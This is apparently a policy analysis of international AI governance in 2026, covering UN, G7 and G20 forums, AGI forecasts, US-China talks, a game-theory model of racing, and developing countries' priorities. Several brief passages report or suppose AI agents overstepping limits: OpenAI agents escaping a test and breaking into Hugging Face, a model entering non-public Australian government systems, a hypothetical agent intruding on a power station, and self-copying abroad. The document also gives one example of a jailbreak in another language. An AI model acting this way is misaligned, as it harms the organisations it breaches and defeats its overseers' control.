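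The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, because a benchmark needs tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, so his conclusion may not hold for every leading company.

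Other measures also changed quickly while the UN was preparing its Dialogue. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Even on Naam's slower estimates, the 2024 chatbots that diplomats had in mind when they drafted the Compact were out of date by the time they met in Geneva.

How much this matters depends on what a forum is trying to write. A rule that names particular capabilities or amounts of computing power might go out of date when task length doubles, but a promise not to deploy models that evade human oversight does not. Some forums also work faster than others. The G7 wrote its code of conduct in under six months, about the time task length takes to double, though far fewer governments had to agree than in larger forums.

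### Forecasts that disagree

A date can give a distant problem some urgency, but forecasters disagree about the date and often about the event. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent later that year. By the end of December the group had moved its dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that the new model put automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, himself predicted around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

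Another forecast from the same month uses a different milestone. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and thought it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, and automating coding is a narrower milestone. Both forecasts could therefore be right, although a delegate who saw only the years might think they conflicted.

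Opinion then shifted back toward shorter timelines. In autumn 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. He thinks this puts progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow this down, so outsiders cannot check the most important step. Naam, using data from different companies, sees the gap between forecasts and reality widening.

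A minister who had quoted the 2027 date in a speech would have looked naive in January 2026 and far-sighted by November, so most ministers would rather not quote a date. Disagreement among forecasts also lets each government pick the one that suits it. Governments can cite the same sentence from Negele and colleagues for 2030 if they want to act quickly or for 2040 if they want to wait.

None of this is a good reason for delay. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive doesn't mean that it is far away, and governments insure against many events whose timing they can't predict. Negele and colleagues asked whether AGI was plausible enough, soon enough, for Europe to plan for it, and concluded that it was without making a precise prediction.

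### Waiting for evidence

Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because of what the UN panel calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but it may arrive too late for them to act. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Guterres told governments "Do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report.

Waiting for clear evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough for governments to agree and act before the harm becomes irreversible. The UN took 21.5 months just to convene a discussion. If an agreement took as long, the evidence would have to arrive nearly two years before the harm became irreversible, and nobody can guarantee that it will.

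The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, which could all produce evidence earlier. But government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so developers partly control how early governments are warned.

Lawyers have an older answer in the precautionary principle. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) state it in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it would already oblige states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how large the risk is. They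 acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours remain disputed. A government could also accept the whole argument and still not know which action would help.

Acting on a wrong forecast can also do harm. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, complained that American policy and much of the economy rested on the idea that AGI was imminent. He added that such scenarios practically serve as marketing for AI companies, which need to raise enormous sums. He wrote this before the evidence of acceleration in 2026, and his confidence that AGI would not come during Donald Trump's second term now looks premature. His complaint about policy is still reasonable, because governments can use a frightening date to justify a race as easily as a treaty. Wiener, who favours precaution, warned that precaution can also create new catastrophic risks. For example, a hasty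 ban on civilian research might push the work into secret military programmes.

Governments could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance what they would do if a model crossed a specified threshold. They would not need to settle the forecast first, and the rule would burden them little if the evidence never came. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul would have worked roughly like this, so their disappearance is harder to justify as prudence.

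### What happened when the forecasts got shorter

Distant benefits do not seem to be the main obstacle, because European policy has lagged even though forecasts are now short enough for leaders to expect to be in office for the consequences. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Negele and colleagues, who quote the speech, found that European policy was fragmented and did not match the potential scale of disruption. They recommended that she commission a report on how to prepare for AGI.

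Other leaders also talked about more powerful AI without doing more to restrain it, as the G7's turn to prosperity and the American agenda for the G20 suggest. Perhaps some of them do not believe the short forecasts. A leader risks little by saying that AI will soon match human reasoning, and the claim helps to justify spending on data centres. Governments that expect AGI in 2040 or never may still be failing to act because the benefits of acting are distant.

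But even a leader who expects AGI within a few years has reasons not to press for multilateral action. In the invented example above, if the whole danger fell within the leader's term, they would still count only 1% of the benefit, up from 0.2%, because the other 99% would go to other countries. A leader who expects AGI next year may also see little point in a forum that needs 21 months to convene a meeting, and may turn to their own security agencies or to the companies instead. A short forecast also gives any country that hopes to build AGI first more to lose by holding back. Negele and colleagues report that the competing superpowers already treat AGI as a strategic priority because they expect it to shift power between them.

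## What do the United States and China want from multilateral forums?

A forum can discuss loss of control without the United States or China, but a limit on frontier models would have little effect without them because their companies develop nearly all of those models. Both governments say that AI carries risks and attend most of the meetings, but they disagree about what the meetings are for. American officials want countries to exchange information and then make their own rules, while Chinese officials call for shared rules and a central role for the UN.

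### The American case

President Donald Trump acknowledges that AI has risks but objects to an international body deciding what to do about them. In November 2026, at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September, he had told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, The Indian Express reported.

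Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, made a fuller argument to the Security Council the next day. He said that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so international bodies should share practices that help each country build its own expertise, not set up a global system of regulation.

Kratsios's argument has some merit. The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and a government that writes a rule it cannot check may end up with one that does nothing or blocks the wrong products. National rules are also easier to repeal than global ones. But Kratsios did not say how much understanding would be enough, and his own government has already intervened by making Anthropic disable two of its models. Domestic expertise also does little to protect a country from dangers that come from abroad. Kenya, for example, could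 train a hundred excellent evaluators and still have no say over what a Californian company builds.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has added a security argument. He says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems. On this view, an international limit is dangerous if it slows American companies more than Chinese ones. The argument depends on American models being safe in American hands, but OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's co-founder said the company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

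### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was the first in the series after Trump returned to office. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how safety became a marginal topic. Participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the discussion of Bengio's international report took place in a back room. Delegates in the main hall heard in the opening address that existential risk was science fiction. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

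During the summit, *The Times* reported that the United States had set a condition that the joint statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the UN. The published statement left out existential risk but mentioned the environment and the UN. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and the United States declined to sign. RUSI notes speculation that wording on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. The United Kingdom also refused, but it wanted the statement to be clearer about global governance and to do more on the harder questions of national security. China signed, which obliged it to do little because the statement contained no firm commitments.

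France was also responsible for the change of subject, having renamed the summit and turned it towards innovation well before Vance arrived. Even if the Americans had asked for nothing, the statement might have included very little about catastrophic risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that governments should move extreme risks from the broad summits to a narrower process. He thought the United States would find this less threatening, since it would cover only the most advanced models and would not require burdensome rules across society. He seems to have been partly right, since American officials did agree to narrow talks on AI risks in 2026, but they held them only with China.

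### The G20 and the supply-chain clubs

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November, and the summit adopted a declaration anyway.

Since taking over the G20 presidency, the United States has tried to stop the group from creating institutions for AI. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official announced on 1 September that Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan calls this procedural approach effective. Blocking a new body removes a place where other governments could draft rules, so Washington does not have to object to each rule separately. The G20 cannot compel its members, but national regulators refer to the language it agrees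 on.

The announcement came before a two-day meeting in North Carolina hosted by Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The guests included the heads of OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, so the American position will meet some resistance in Miami. Existing bodies can also bring AI risks to the G20. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

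The United States cooperates internationally on AI when it can choose its partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of allied and friendly countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with similar aims. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026), the nine other signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories promise to protect goods, software and knowledge that would give an adversary a real military or intelligence advantage if stolen, and plan a joint working group on subjects including AI security and resilience.

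Such a club can agree quickly because its members already want much the same thing, but it cannot restrain Chinese developers. Its main purpose is to protect a technological lead, so a member that wanted it to slow down frontier AI would be asking for nearly the opposite of what it had signed.

### The Chinese case

Chinese officials argue that AI belongs to everyone. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the November declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to ideological dividing lines and exclusive "small circles", etnet reports. China had set out the principle in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. The initiative also supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The following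 year, China applied the same principle in a request for practical help, sponsoring a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building.

The position also suits China's interests. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it has a veto in the Security Council and good relations with many of the developing countries that make up most of the General Assembly. A principle of equal access would be an argument against American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The American position equally suits the United States, which has the leading AI companies, so the fit with China's interests doesn't show that Chinese officials are insincere.

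In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to APEC leaders that autumn. The proposal emphasised cooperating on innovation and using development to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. It is slightly at odds with China's support for the UN, because the host of a new organisation usually has more influence over its staff and agenda than China has in New York or Geneva. But countries that cannot buy or train frontier models may prefer an organisation that offers them help to one that mainly warns them about AI.

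Xi has spoken fairly directly about loss of control. He told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai that July. When China chaired APEC's work in 2026, officials discussed the "safe deployment and responsible application" of AI, in the words of a Chinese diplomat quoted in CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. That phrase can refer to ordinary product safety as well as loss of control.

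These statements do not explain how anyone outside China would check that its models were under control. The 2023 initiative asks states to respect each other's sovereignty, and neither it nor the Shanghai proposal offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. China also stayed out of the Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds. It has resisted outside checks before, notably on its greenhouse gas emissions at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. The United States seems no more likely to accept Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. The two governments disagree about whether to have international rules, but both would object to foreigners checking compliance on their own territory.

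### An invented example of the strategic problem

Two governments that fear the same disaster might still fail to prevent it. Suppose that each has to choose between racing towards more powerful AI and holding back until it is safer. Using invented numbers, suppose that each gains 6 if both hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both race, each gains only 2, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. Each country that races also adds a probability *p* of a disaster in which each country would lose 100. Each country's expected loss from disaster is therefore 100*p* with one racer and 200*p* with two.

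| What the governments do | Payoff to A, ignoring disaster | If *p* = 2% | If *p* = 5% | If *p* = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | −5 | −7 | −10 | −13 |
| Both race | 2 | −2 | −8 | −14 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 − 100*p* by racing and 6 by holding back, so racing is better for A when *p* is below 4%. If B races, A gets 2 − 200*p* by racing and −5 − 100*p* by holding back, so racing is better when *p* is below 7%. A tolerates more risk when B races because racing then also keeps A from falling behind.

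When *p* is below 4%, each government races whatever the other does. At 2%, each ends up with −2 when it could have had 6 if both held back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 7%, each does better to hold back whatever the other does, so they hardly need an agreement. Between 4% and 7%, each does best to do what it expects the other to do.

A shared estimate of the risk therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Suppose Chinese experts put *p* at 5% and American experts put it at 2%. The United States will race whatever China does. A Chinese government that knows this will race too, although by its own estimate its expected payoff is −8. If the American experts raised their estimate to 5%, both countries could hold back and each receive a payoff of 6.

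They would also have to trust each other's judgment. When *p* is 5%, holding back gives A a payoff of 6 rather than 5 if B also holds back, but −10 rather than −8 if B races. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A public estimate from scientists whom both countries accept could provide that confidence better than secret estimates from two intelligence agencies. But nobody knows how to measure *p* precisely, and agreement would not always help, because both governments would race if they accepted an estimate of 2%.

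In the same example, safety research can leave both governments worse off. If researchers cut *p* from 5% to 2% while both governments were holding back, each would prefer to race, and their payoffs would fall from 6 to −2. If the governments were already racing, the same research would raise their payoffs from −8 to −2. Governments that cooperate on making AI safer may therefore still need an agreement on how fast to develop it.

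The example assumes that neither side can race in secret. With *p* at 2%, a country that promised to hold back but raced undetected would get 8 instead of 6. If the other country found out and raced too, the cheater would get −2. On average, cheating beats keeping the promise only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Even imperfect inspection could therefore support an agreement, if inspectors found the cheating before one country's lead became decisive. This makes the two governments' aversion to inspection a more serious obstacle than it looks.

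The example also treats governments as the racers, although companies train the models. A company keeps much of the profit from racing and would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global disaster, so it may want to race at levels of risk that its own government would reject. The two sides' prospects also differ. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, each may hope to get the payoff of 10 from racing alone, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

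### The direct talks of 2026

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry later described the meeting between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their existing arrangements for trade talks.

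After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in wording doesn't imply a disagreement about which systems the dialogue covers.

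The announcements did not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the public documents still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or how the other side should respond to a warning. Suppose that an AI agent from an American company broke into the network of a Chinese power station during a test. A prompt warning could persuade Beijing that it was not under attack, but Washington could send one only if the company had told it about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The channel would therefore depend on domestic regulation of a kind that the Trump administration has been reluctant to introduce.

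The plans grew somewhat in November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good. Trump told NBC that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

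Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in decisions on major military action. No written statement released after the talks mentions this, according to VOA. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no military limits, and American officials have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the whole operation. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but it is not yet a commitment, because without a text nobody could tell whether either side had broken it. It may also have been easy to reach, since neither government has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a war. It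 is therefore little evidence of whether they would slow frontier model development.

The leaders discussed AI in November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had also set a separate exchange for 27 November, but it is unconfirmed whether that exchange took place.

### Do direct talks replace the forums or prepare them?

The United States and China can settle some questions between themselves that would stall among all 193 UN member states. They announced their climate targets together in November 2014, and nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement 13 months later. If the two governments agreed on how to define an AI incident or test models, other countries could adopt the same definition or method.

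In 2014, however, both governments wanted the wider agreement. Trump promised to oppose global regulation of AI at the APEC summit where he met Xi, and his officials are asking the G20 not to create a body that could take the work further. The dialogue is also part of a negotiation over tariffs and farm purchases, so a trade dispute could interrupt it, although the leaders still talked about AI in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on chips.

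Direct talks also leave out other countries that AI incidents affect. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, during an internal exercise. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, which agreed in November to start its own AI dialogue with China, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. Reporting incidents to one place is attractive because connecting every pair of UN members would take 18,528 separate channels, which nobody proposes.

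Experts commenting on the talks expect modest results. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the current relationship allows, although he values dialogue for building confidence.

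The direct talks between the United States and China have so far produced too little to replace multilateral forums. They could prepare for multilateral decisions if the two governments published definitions and tests that other countries could use. China would have a reason to agree, since it says it wants shared rules. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could propose a definition of a serious AI incident to the other members. The United States objects to new international bodies, but the G20 could adopt a definition without creating one.

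## Why do most other governments put access and development first?

Apart from the United States and China, very few of the UN's 193 members have a company that builds frontier models, and the other 191 governments want different things from an AI forum than those two do. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the UN asked governments, companies, campaigners and researchers for their priorities. It had received 1,532 written submissions by the 30 April 2026 deadline, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to a UN announcement that IT-Online republished.

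### What the ranking measured

The form that the OECD (2026) filled in listed seven themes and asked respondents to select up to four. Respondents did not rank the themes, so "first" presumably means selected most often. If ten governments all chose capacity-building and nine also chose safety, capacity-building would come first even though nearly all wanted both. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, chose both. The announcement gives no totals, so the gap among governments could be wide or very narrow.

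It also gives no ranking by region. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. Much of the support for safety therefore probably came from campaigners in the same regions as the governments that wanted capacity-building. Rich governments also had priorities other than safety. The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes* reports that the EU asked for help with capacity, compatible rules and an explicit focus on children, with safety and security as one item on a long list.

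Those who chose the theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" were not necessarily prioritising catastrophic risk. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and a coalition that works on human rights in technology, asked the Dialogue to move beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological ones and to prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. The capacity theme was more concrete, and a government that chose it was asking for something it could use. In the United Nations' wording, the theme covers access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries.

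### What African governments say about long-term risk

The form had no box for long-term risk, so the consultation reveals little about it. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, looked for long-term risk in African government documents. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries (twelve, according to their introduction) and the African Union.

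They read every document in full because the collection was too small and varied for software to sort reliably by topic. They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They sorted governments' speeches into those that mainly promoted growth, those that mainly promoted responsible governance, and those that combined the two.

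All fourteen strategies scored high on development, and so did the speeches of every government except Morocco's. Attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
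| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda scored lower in speeches than in strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. The differences are mostly small, and audiences vary. But if leaders leave out the risks their own officials write about, those risks are less likely to have a sponsor abroad.

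"Safety" in the table covers ethics, governance and risk management in general. Iluobe and Selvan also separated "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance, from "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies and advanced systems that pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Loss of control is a structural risk. They found that governments wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks.

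This is their most relevant finding for international forums, but readers cannot easily check it because neither results table rates structural risk separately. The category is also very broad. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which seem structural by the study's definition but have little to do with losing control of an AI system. Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that structural risks seemingly get "no attention at all" is stronger than their findings support.

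The researchers acknowledge other limits. Strategies often promise more than a government can carry out. The study covers only speeches mainly about AI, and it leaves out some material because of language and translation problems. The countries studied are among the most active on AI in Africa, where most states have no AI strategy, so the researchers expect attention to safety to be lower across the continent than in these countries. They coded no strategies from other continents, so the study cannot show that African governments neglect long-term risk more than others do, including the G7 members, whose statement at Kananaskis was about prosperity.

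### Reasons to ask for access

Governments without frontier developers have little influence over the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A minister in Zambia can decide whether schools use an AI tutor but has no say in whether an American company trains a more powerful model, so it is reasonable for the minister to spend more time on the first question.

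They also have more urgent needs. The head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, reminded the Dialogue that 2.2 billion people are still offline. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, argued that Africa should not be discussing AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. On this view, a country should turn to AI safety only after it has met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the harms are already happening, and cite altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election. That is a good argument for rules on disinformation, but it gives little support for action on loss of control, which Kenyan voters have not experienced.

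Their more practical explanation is that familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations. A data protection office knows how to handle a leaked patient database, but few governments have an office that would know how to handle an AI system that copied itself abroad.

Dependence on foreign suppliers makes access more urgent. When Washington made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, any hospital whose patient records system relied on one of them would have had to find a replacement or stop using the system. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research report by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues based on surveys and interviews with experts, lists dependence on foreign technology firms among the obstacles to a common Latin American approach, along with scarce resources and the lack of a regional framework. A government in this position has good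 reason to want its own computers, or an open model, which anyone can download and the supplier cannot later disable.

Governments may also worry that rich countries will use safety rules to keep them out. If every developer of an advanced model needed a licence, secure buildings and months of testing, OpenAI could pay for them but a university in Dakar probably could not. China appeals to this worry when it insists that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. A narrow limit on frontier models would not affect the university today, because it trains nothing that large. But the rules can expand, and the countries that write them may want to protect their own exports.

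### Middle powers have something to lose

The United Kingdom, France and India are in a different position because they have research talent, capital or a very large market. They can hope for a share of the industry, but they risk losing it if they antagonise the companies that might invest.

France has courted AI companies most openly. At its invitation, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French developer Mistral had lunch with G7 leaders in Évian. Tanner and colleagues see this as a continuation of France's strategy at the Paris summit. A host that wants a company to build its next data centre there is badly placed to propose a rule the company opposes. France may have a second motive, since a limit on frontier models could stop Mistral from catching up with its American competitors.

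The United Kingdom did more than any other government to bring catastrophic risk into the forums in 2023, and it has its own testing institute. But the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models, so the country could lose information as well as investment if it offends them. India hosted a summit on spreading AI's benefits, a theme that suits its claim to speak for developing countries and its interest in attracting suppliers. In November 2026, both countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain, which is separate from the 2025 Pax Silica declaration.

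Smaller countries have joined similar arrangements. In June, 34 governments signed a statement with the United States favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten partners, including Germany, the EU and El Salvador, joined Pax Silica at the same meeting. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue less than two weeks later. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. These governments can still ask for limits on frontier AI, but they might lose the benefits of these arrangements if they do.

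This account of the middle powers' motives is an inference from their behaviour. Governments rarely announce that they dropped a proposal to please a supplier, and some may sincerely believe that growth matters more. *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026) suggests that governments are also reticent because they now treat advanced models, chips and data centres as instruments of national power, and discussing security immediately exposes their competing interests.

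### Would they not suffer from a catastrophe too?

The obvious objection to these priorities is that these countries seem to have even more reason than the United States or China to want limits on frontier AI. They would suffer fully from a global catastrophe and could not prevent it by themselves, but they would receive only a small share of the profits from the race that might cause it. Iluobe and Selvan make the related argument that African governments should join safety forums now because the rules will be hard to change once others have written them.

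The objection is right that these countries have an interest in safety, but any one of them may still gain more by spending its limited diplomatic effort on something else. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe that has a 5% probability, and a treaty would halve that probability. The treaty is then worth 25 units to the country. If the country's own lobbying raises the chance of a treaty by 0.1 percentage points, the lobbying is worth 0.025 units. If the same effort would instead give it a one-in-five chance of a computing grant worth 1 unit, that effort is worth 0.2 units. Lobbying for the grant is therefore eight times as valuable, even though the treaty itself is worth 25 times as much as the grant.

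If 50 such countries lobbied together and raised the chance of a treaty by 10 percentage points, each would gain 2.5 units, much more than it could expect from the grant. But each would be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. If every member contributes equally, a country that left would reduce the chance of a treaty by 0.2 points. It would lose 0.05 units, but could then pursue the grant worth 0.2. The numbers are invented, but they show why a common position would matter so much. Developing countries already negotiate as a bloc at the UN, which could make a common position easier to reach.

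Some African governments will accept language on severe risks when another government brings the text. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, whose sponsors were the United Kingdom and South Korea. Singapore, a small state without a leading frontier developer, has helped bring researchers together to set priorities for AI safety. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Iluobe and Selvan. Morocco is the best African example of a government that emphasises the risks of advanced AI, but the study does not show that Morocco has campaigned abroad for limits.

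The governments leading on AI safety mostly have money and technical staff. Perhaps expertise makes governments worry, or perhaps only rich governments can afford to act on concerns that others share. Either explanation suggests that capacity-building could eventually increase support for safety, provided it trains people to evaluate models as well as use them.

### Combining access and safety

Some campaigners have already asked for both limits on dangerous AI and support for development. Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026) asked for moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks, as well as financing and capacity-building. Its later *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for money to build regional auditing facilities in developing countries. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)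 proposed starting from "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which all countries share a duty, but those that contributed more to the problem and can afford more do more about it.

In a bargain along these lines, the countries with frontier developers would limit the most dangerous models and pay for computing time, training and testing centres elsewhere. The other countries would report incidents, protect any advanced models they host, and support the limits in the General Assembly. Local testing is one benefit Washington could expect for its money. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety evaluations designed outside Africa do not transfer reliably to African settings. A model might, for example, refuse to help make a pathogen when asked in English but agree when asked in Hausa. That fault would endanger people everywhere,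 and testers in Nigeria would be more likely to find it than testers in San Francisco.

Ebner and colleagues found that cooperation is most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared classification of risks, because countries can do all three without sharing sensitive technical details or computing power. The danger is that governments will agree to these and leave out limits on AI. UN Secretary-General Guterres announced a network for capacity-building in Geneva and pressed for a Global Fund for AI. A fund with no safety conditions would give poorer countries useful help without committing anyone to limits. But if donors attach conditions, recipients may see them as another way for rich countries to control the technology.

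Even a well-designed bargain would leave some conflicts between access and safety. The UN put open AI models in the Dialogue's theme on closing divides because they are cheap to adapt and reduce dependence on suppliers. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies after discovering a dangerous ability. A model that runs on the company's servers is easier to monitor and correct, but the company or its government can switch it off, so the safer kind of access leaves a country more dependent. Donors could reduce the problem by guaranteeing continued service, though this depends on the government behind the guarantee keeping its word, or by helping to run hosted models on regional servers under joint control.

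Limits on frontier models would also delay some benefits. A clinic that wants help reading X-rays can probably use a smaller model today, so it would lose little at first, but it would lose more if a limit held back frontier models for years, because abilities that first appear in the most expensive models tend to reach cheap ones later.

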